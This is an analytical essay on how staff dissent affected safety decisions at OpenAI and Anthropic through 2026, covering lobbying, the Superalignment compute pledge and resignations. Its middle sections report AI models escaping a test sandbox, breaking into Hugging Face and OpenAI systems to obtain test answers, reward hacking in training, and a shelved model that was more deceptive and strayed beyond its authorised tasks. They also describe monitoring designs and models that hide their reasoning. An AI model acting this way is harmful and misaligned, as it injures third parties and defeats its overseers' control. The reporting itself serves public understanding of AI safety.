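The June statement did not change what OpenAI was asking legislators to do. It distanced the company from a group it said it had never funded. The statement's practical use was to reassure people, as the researcher Shantanu Jain recognised when he said that staff could "now show congressional staff this blogpost".

The change in Illinois was more substantial. Within weeks of the staff complaints, OpenAI dropped its support for the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, which Transformer calls much stronger. SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers, as did SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed two years earlier. On this point, the company had come to support a requirement like the one the employees' letter supported in 2024.

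Staff pressure may have helped, but Lehane also had a political reason to change course. Congress was not passing the single national law that OpenAI wanted, and he had begun persuading Democratic states to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt for the whole country. He calls this plan "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described it on 20 May, before the company's statement about the super PAC. Supporting a moderately strict bill in Illinois fits that plan.

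OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a federal law with annual audits, protection for whistleblowers and evaluation of the most capable models by a government testing centre before release. It also says the law should not give companies blanket protection from liability, which is hard to reconcile with the Illinois bill OpenAI had just stopped supporting.

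The testing centre could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead without penalty. Once in place, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The blogger Zvi, who had often criticised the company, wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the proposals were much better than he expected.

OpenAI has therefore consistently wanted federal policy to take precedence over state AI laws. In 2024, Kwon wanted federal rules instead of California's. In 2025 the company supported the ten-year ban on state laws, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and in 2026 it still wanted Congress to override the states on frontier safety. But it became willing to accept stricter rules and to let states act first. Those are real concessions, since a ban with no federal law behind it would have left companies almost free of regulation.

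By September, OpenAI was asking for more regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules before Congress adjourned and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening synthetic DNA orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had changed its position because of a recent jump in capabilities.

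In one respect, the endorsements took little commitment, because all four bills had already passed the legislature. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* adds that large laboratories already do everything on the company's federal list, so the rules would burden smaller rivals more. Lehane answers part of this objection by limiting the frontier requirements to a handful of well-funded developers, but it is still easier for a company to support rules it already meets.

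Lehane cited an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. This is probably the main way scientists affect policy at such companies. Pachocki doesn't need a formal say in lobbying if those who do have one believe his account of what the models can do. His essay was also convenient by September, when OpenAI had to explain why its models had broken into another company's servers. Lehane might have asked for stricter rules after that incident even if Pachocki had written nothing.

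A company's public positions are hard to check against what its lobbyists say in private. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on and how much it spent, but companies don't have to disclose which amendments they asked for. OpenAI could publicly support a bill while privately trying to weaken it, and outsiders might never know.

### Freedom, or friends on both sides?

Sneha Revanur, president of the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggest OpenAI's employees feel able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". Few companies have staff who would openly fund a campaign opposing their own president's. No one is known to have lost a job over these donations.

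Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have power in the labour market because their talent is hard to replace. If she is right, their freedom comes more from their bargaining position than from OpenAI's culture, and colleagues who are easier to replace may not have it.

A more suspicious reading is that the division suits OpenAI. Brockman's donations please the White House and investors who dislike regulation, while company researchers' donations and the June statement reassure politicians who want stricter rules. OpenAI can say that neither side speaks for it. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accuses OpenAI of trying to create a "buffer" between itself and Leading the Future.

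Probably no one planned this. A company trying to stay on good terms with both sides would hardly want its staff arguing with its head of global affairs, or its president apologising to staff. But OpenAI could still benefit from the division, and Lehane's part in setting up the super PAC makes it harder to treat Brockman's donations as a purely private matter. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that executives' donations can be a serious risk to a company and that boards should consider the effect on its reputation.

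A bill that OpenAI disliked would be a better test than the donations. For instance, OpenAI's proposals would deny the government the power to block a release. If Congress considered a bill granting that power, and OpenAI let its safety researchers testify for the bill while Lehane testified against it, Revanur's reading would be much easier to believe.

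## Did dissent at OpenAI change what it spent on safety?

Objections to the president's donations cost OpenAI nothing, but its safety researchers were asking for computing power, which was expensive and which the company also needed to train new models and run ChatGPT. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised them some, so outsiders can compare the pledge with what people who knew the work say the researchers received.

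### The 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

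They admitted that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent system or stop it from "going rogue". The methods of the time relied on people judging a model's behaviour, which people could not reliably do for a system much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

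The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluded anything acquired later, and was spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether this meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant 5 percent a year and OpenAI's computing power doubled annually, the promised amount would have fallen from 5 percent of the company's total in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

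It was also unclear who could use the chips. The announcement first linked the 20 percent to the new team's effort, but further down said the computing power was for solving the problem and that many teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' research toward the 20 percent. It could not fairly have counted routine safety work on ChatGPT, because the announcement described Superalignment as being in addition to that work.

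### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the promise could be read as giving the company until July 2027 to deliver. But the team was already asking for more chips, and managers kept refusing.

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could apply for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had been denied. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make those decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage of computing capacity held back its more ambitious ideas.

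These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares under the exit agreements then in force. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike later complained under his own name about computing power, which makes the anonymous accounts easier to believe.

### The attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other directors involved in the dismissal left the board.

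The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's removal was a fight over safety, as people often remember it. The board said it removed him because he had not been consistently candid with it. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days before Altman returned, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was part of at least one director's complaint about honesty. There is no public evidence that the directors were fighting over Superalignment's chips.

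Whatever the directors intended, their failure probably left the safety team with less computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after the board fight, while one said it had existed from the start, and they could both be right. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. He never went back to work at OpenAI after the fight, although he did not formally leave until the following May.

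### Leike resigns and OpenAI dissolves the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

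Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to focus on testing the models OpenAI was then developing rather than on theoretical ways to make much later models safe. This is defensible because researchers can learn from how a real model fails. But Leike's team existed because its founders expected such testing to stop working once models became smarter than their testers. Neither Altman nor Brockman said whether the team had received the promised computing power.

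Leike's protest therefore did not get him the resource he wanted. It may have hastened the end of the team, since OpenAI had just lost both of the team's leaders, but the managers' preference for work on current models better explains the decision. They had been turning down the team's requests for months before he spoke publicly.

More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future, human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and his count is rough, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risk was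 crucial.

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it dissolved the Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven members, and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that by August Achiam had also left, along with head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

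In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. Leike's criticism may or may not have prompted this, but the committee still existed two years later, when OpenAI needed someone to oversee the investigation of a much more serious problem.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test without the filters that normally stop customers from using a model for attacks. The models could install software packages through an internal server but had no other access to the internet.

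The models found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models guessed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. An internal research prototype did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already named publicly.

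OpenAI had ignored several warnings. About two months earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using a software tool as a message board, and had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the message board, but the staff on call let the test continue. No public account mentions anyone who argued for stopping it.

OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one case, a model had to recreate a program. Instead, it exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success.

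### What OpenAI shut down

The next three months brought a series of decisions in both directions:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shuts down the service in which models run code during training, then restores it with restrictions |
| 7 August | Pauses work on Astra, an upcoming model, that does not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
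| 28 August | Starts training a significantly more powerful model |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Shelves the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The incident itself explains the July shutdown. OpenAI acted on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems and a day before telling the public. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and later deactivated and encrypted the prototype. OpenAI said the controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

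Outside pressure grew afterwards. By 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, other states asked it to preserve documents, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). This pressure probably influenced how much OpenAI disclosed, but it came too late to explain the first shutdown.

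Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but on 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in the model. That is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, first published in December 2023. A model reaches this level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

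OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The immediate cause of the pause was a test result, and no one needed to resign or write an open letter. The safety staff who had helped write such rules may deserve some credit.

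### What the August pause cost

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named both the Hugging Face breach and Astra as reasons for acting. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it described the pause as a commitment it had put into action after the incident.

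In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to slower AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before OpenAI set this expectation, the staff on call let a test continue after an alert.

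OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Its 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of all the computing power it had secured, so the matching figure does not mean that the company finally kept the pledge. The monitoring also protects current training runs, while Superalignment was doing research for systems that did not exist yet.

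*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who said that investigating the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing power. OpenAI could easily afford that. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) cites reports that the company made an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, or more than $15 million every three hours. The delays to research probably cost much more, but OpenAI has said only that they came at "great cost".

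OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the Astra restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads analysed and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Unlike the earlier shutdown, which had sharply reduced this kind of training, the Astra restrictions mostly moved it to other models.

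OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it makes the slowdown look less impressive. It also means that pausing one model is a poor measure of safety investment, because a company can restrict its most dangerous model and still do nearly as much training as before.

Some sceptical internet users quoted by 刘 suspected that the pause was marketing, or that laboratories would start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could not rule this out in August. The technical report published eight days later makes it less likely that the pause was only a pretext, because it described a breach serious enough to justify a pause. Altman also said that OpenAI expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

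He was right about the next release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restrictions on it. The company had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. Training of the more powerful model also began only ten days after OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It is unclear whether this training was the run on hold or an earlier stage of training for another model.

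Axios reported that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left OpenAI had there been no pause. If so, dissent mattered even when nobody voiced it, because managers could see who had already left. His view is plausible, but he was judging from outside the company, and Altman gave a different reason for the pause. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment.

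### The chief scientist calls for slower development

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, had already signed "Pacing the Frontier". In an essay published in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

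His main worry is generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. The models that attacked Hugging Face obeyed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. They had learned some limits without applying the principle behind them. A smarter model will meet more unfamiliar situations, and its behaviour in them will be harder to predict.

OpenAI has checked its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, or chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing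 it down.

Pachocki still saw a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, which is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. The two positions can be reconciled if companies build defensive systems only as fast as they can check them. But Pachocki set no limit on speed and did not say what evidence would show that OpenAI was going too fast.

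He does not seem to have been contradicting anyone at OpenAI. The company published the essay on its site, with a post admitting it did not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes an "existential debate" inside OpenAI but names no executive who argued against him. The clearest public opponent was Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said the country could not pause because China would not.

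The essay also had no visible effect on spending. When Pachocki published it, OpenAI had already imposed the August restrictions, and the stronger training run had been under way for nine days. Two days after the essay, the company announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Pachocki may have privately helped bring about the August pause, and he spoke for OpenAI at the briefing before its announcement. In public, he explained company policy more than he opposed it.

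He wanted outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards, but OpenAI was not yet acting on this view everywhere. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed out the same week that the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

### A cancelled launch and a resignation

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

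This is the strongest example of OpenAI putting safety ahead of a product. The company gave up a planned launch, and the person in charge of safety explained why. As with the August restrictions, the most likely cause is that the model failed a test against standards OpenAI had raised after the summer. No public account describes an executive who wanted to release the model anyway. It is also unclear how much OpenAI lost by giving up the launch, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

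David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, announced his resignation days after the cancellation. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this approach no longer suited such powerful systems. He described his colleagues as smart and hardworking, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

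The cancelled launch is some evidence against Robinson, since OpenAI had just stopped rushing one release. The Hugging Face breach supports him, because a single decision by staff on call had let a dangerous test continue. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working with more outside testers and keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. All of these efforts had begun before he left, so his resignation probably caused none of them.

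OpenAI's dismissal of three workers in October makes the comparison with 2024 less flattering. In an open letter, the three warned that the dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Even if OpenAI was right that they had mishandled sensitive information, its chief scientist could warn of disaster in the company's name while less senior critics lost their jobs.

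OpenAI continued to work on containment. On 23 October its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks it had meant to isolate. It was better for OpenAI to find these routes in its own tests than for a model to find them during training, as had happened in July.

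### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

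Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Companies already calculate it during training, so it is easy to report. Its weakness as a safety limit is that it doesn't measure how well a model behaves. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment, and a model can be worse aligned than another without predicting text any better.

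This is the clearest case of the chief scientist influencing the executives, who adopted both his call for slower progress and his way of measuring it. They did not commit OpenAI to a particular limit if its rivals refused, so the proposal changed the company's position but had not yet changed how it used its chips.

### Why 2026 went differently from 2024

Sutskever and Pachocki both held the title of chief scientist, so the title does not explain Pachocki's influence. Sutskever also had a board seat and jointly led the team that needed the computing power, but he lost much of his influence when he tried and failed to remove Altman. Pachocki stayed on good enough terms with Altman to help write OpenAI's strategy.

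They were also asking for different things. Superalignment wanted chips for research that might be useful years later, which would have left fewer for teams with more immediate uses. By 2026 OpenAI needed safety work to keep training models at all. Pachocki expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on whether developers could trust their monitoring. After July, even an executive who cared only about the next model would have had a reason to fund better containment.

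The breach made the danger much harder to dismiss. In 2023 OpenAI said superintelligence "seems far off now", although it thought it might arrive within the decade. Three years later its own models had broken into another company, and legal investigators were asking for documents. Pachocki had server logs as evidence of the danger, whereas Leike had relied on a forecast.

OpenAI's rules mattered too. The 2023 pledge had no schedule, no agreed way of counting and no one with the power to enforce it. The Preparedness Framework set out what OpenAI should do once a model might have reached a particular level of danger, so OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even without the Hugging Face breach. But the company still judged its own models, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework.

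Competition is a weaker explanation for the pause. OpenAI paused in August, days after Anthropic said that a pause on its own most capable models was unnecessary if it followed its safeguards. The pause also came before Altman backed Dario Amodei's call for an industry slowdown, which by September had reduced the risk of slowing down alone.

OpenAI made Pachocki's view its policy partly because the executives could keep building more powerful models under it, so the decision doesn't show that the company had learned to listen to dissent. Robinson wanted more caution than the company was offering, and he left, as Leike had.

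OpenAI kept one part of Superalignment's plan, which was to build an AI system that could do alignment research. The company now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it could also work on alignment. Pachocki argues that most progress in alignment has come from work that also made models more capable. If he is right, it will be hard to say how many of OpenAI's chips are for safety, and the company could call much of its ordinary research a safety investment.

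OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether dissent changed its safety spending, including how much computing power it gives to alignment research, how many people work on safety, what the August pause cost, and how large the postponed training run was. Nor has it accounted for the 20 percent it promised. It may never have come close to spending that amount on alignment, or it may have spent it several times over, because its computing power has grown so much since 2023.

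## What followed when Anthropic's safety leads said it had no plan for superintelligence?

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic's alignment science publicly supported a colleague who had just quit, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He said this at a company where safety researchers would seem to have less to protest about than Jan Leike or David Robinson had at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of catastrophe himself. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company and have long pitched it as the more safety-minded of the two.

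### Five days in September

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent four months at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He posted his resignation on X late on Tuesday 8 September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Nolan's date of Monday is probably a mistake, because Ali (2026), a journalist, wrote in a note timed at 9.24pm on Tuesday in California that Coxon had resigned "earlier today".

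Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". His criticism of Anthropic is in one respect harsher, because people who know the danger have less excuse. He said he was leaving the industry and asked other researchers whether they would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

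Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he says he has nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, so it is unlikely that he was trying to help it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, replied the same evening that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc dates the reply to the next day, but Ali's note already described it. Along with his estimate of more than 10 percent and his remark about the missing plan, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He presented the estimate as his own and the rest as what he and his colleagues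 thought. He replied so quickly that Anthropic is unlikely to have approved the wording.

By Wednesday morning, Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, had posted his own thread, this one with a note that he was speaking in a personal capacity. He wrote that senior employees worry more than junior ones, and he blamed commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors for the companies' decision to carry on. Anthropic issued no response to the resignation and is not known to have disciplined Hubinger or Marks.

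On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a slowdown, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Hubinger's reaction was friendly. He quoted the essay in a post and wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, *AI employees sound alarm*, 2026).

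### Was this a disagreement at all?

Amodei and his researchers held similar views on the size of the danger. In January he had published a 19,000-word essay in which he called disaster plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor. He thought AI systems might seize power, or that autocratic states might use them for repression. He judged the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been three years before (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he complained about "doomerism", which he thought often used language better suited to religion or science fiction, and Coxon told Axios that the word doom was "kind of silly".

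The two sides sound further apart when they discuss probabilities. Amodei wrote in November that the risks can never reach zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10 percent. An investor would find Amodei's statement much more reassuring, but the two are compatible because Amodei was describing what careful developers could achieve, while Hubinger was forecasting what will happen, including the effects of bad choices.

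Hubinger's number is also fairly ordinary for his field. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey set no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is somewhat more worried than the typical respondent. All of these figures are personal guesses about something that has never happened, and Stanciuc points out that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower.

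If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, Anthropic is an exception to the familiar picture of worried scientists working for complacent managers. Outsiders can't check his claim, but Amodei and four other co-founders signed the July letter on pacing, which gives it some support.

Amodei's position is harder to reconcile with the remark that Anthropic has no plan. In his November essay, Amodei says one reason to continue is his belief that AI can be built safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Hubinger hadn't contradicted him, because something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. The dispute is over how long a company may keep building more powerful systems because it believes a solution exists. Coxon thought Anthropic had already gone on too long, while Hubinger thought it reasonable to stay and keep looking.

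### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei argues that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one careful company dropping out would not prevent it. The danger depends heavily on how developers train a model, how well they can examine it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company can show that good practices are workable, which puts pressure on the others to adopt them.

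Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This depends on the best researchers wanting to work at Anthropic, which is partly why he wants it to have leading models.

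In his September essay, Amodei also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show researchers both what works and what goes wrong. On this view, a safety team without access to frontier models would be studying the wrong models.

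Coxon objects that every company can reason this way. Anthropic believes that no competitor will be as responsible, so it should build superintelligence first. OpenAI and Meta can believe the same about themselves. They can't all be right, but if each sincerely believes it, they will all race.

The objection shows that Anthropic's confidence in itself is weak evidence, because its rivals would feel just as confident if they were mistaken. It doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, since one of the companies may really be the most careful. Coxon also suspected that people at Anthropic exaggerated the threat from others, which would mean the company has more time than it thinks. He told Axios of what "sometimes feels like" an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helps to justify pushing ahead.

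Amodei denies that a race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he acknowledges "a real tension", because his strategy works better if Anthropic is ahead, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. The evidence is mixed on whether the benefit outweighs the harm. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, as Amodei would have predicted. Google and Meta took longer, and pressure from governments at the Seoul summit explains their policies at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

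By September, Amodei no longer considered that example enough, and he asked governments to help companies coordinate. This brought him closer to Coxon, who, in Stanciuc's summary, did not think private companies should make such decisions alone. They still disagreed about what a company should do before any government acts.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic had once given a firmer answer to that question. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company committed to hold back more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it abandoned a unilateral commitment in the policy, as Stanciuc records.

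The change follows from the argument for staying at the frontier. If a pause by one careful company only hands the lead to careless ones, a promise to pause alone is a mistake. But the promise was the best reply to Coxon's objection, because it would have made Anthropic stop at a point it had chosen before it knew how much it would give up by stopping. Amodei's assurance that "we would stop" depends instead on his changing his mind when Anthropic has the most to lose. At OpenAI, a written rule restrained the Astra model, whereas Leike's protest had failed to win computing power. Anthropic weakened its equivalent rule seven months before Hubinger's post.

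Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the same month. No public evidence shows that he left over the policy, and one account blames government pressure instead.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei had already made some of his strongest proposals in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft. He wanted a qualified outside body to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. In 2025 Anthropic had asked only that companies disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that legislators shouldn't get ahead of themselves.

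| Date in 2026 | What he asked governments to do | What Anthropic committed to or did alone |
|---|---|---|
| June | Require outside testing; take power to block or reverse releases | Published a detailed legislative proposal |
| September | Require outside evaluators inside companies; help companies agree limits on speed; seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states | Promised to admit evaluators |
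| November | Add power to block risky training and a waiting period between model generations | Delayed one model's training; paused general releases of new advanced models; promised a 14-day wait |

The evaluators Amodei proposed in September would have roughly the same access as an employee. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without such evaluators, a company that agreed to slow down could cheat, and its rivals would know it could.

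He also said that another year or two before models become critically dangerous "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies used the time for alignment research. This is the nearest he comes to answering Hubinger, but it is a way to gain time to find a plan for superintelligence, not such a plan itself. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe, Nolan writes, although that requires people to trust the stronger models first.

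Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes what followed in November. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to keep people involved as AI takes over more of the work of building new models. Amodei presents the delay as an experiment and a small first step, and the law he proposes might require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

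A fixed wait slows development more when new models come faster. If each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8 percent longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it a third to a half longer. But if AI sped up research until a generation took two weeks, even the 14-day wait would halve the pace. The 14-day wait would therefore slow development only slightly now, but much more in the situation Amodei fears most. A company could get around the wait by calling its research safety work, and Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

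Amodei would also let states go further than federal law in most areas, whereas OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety. He rejects a halt to development in both essays, arguing in the second that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

### Did the dissent move him?

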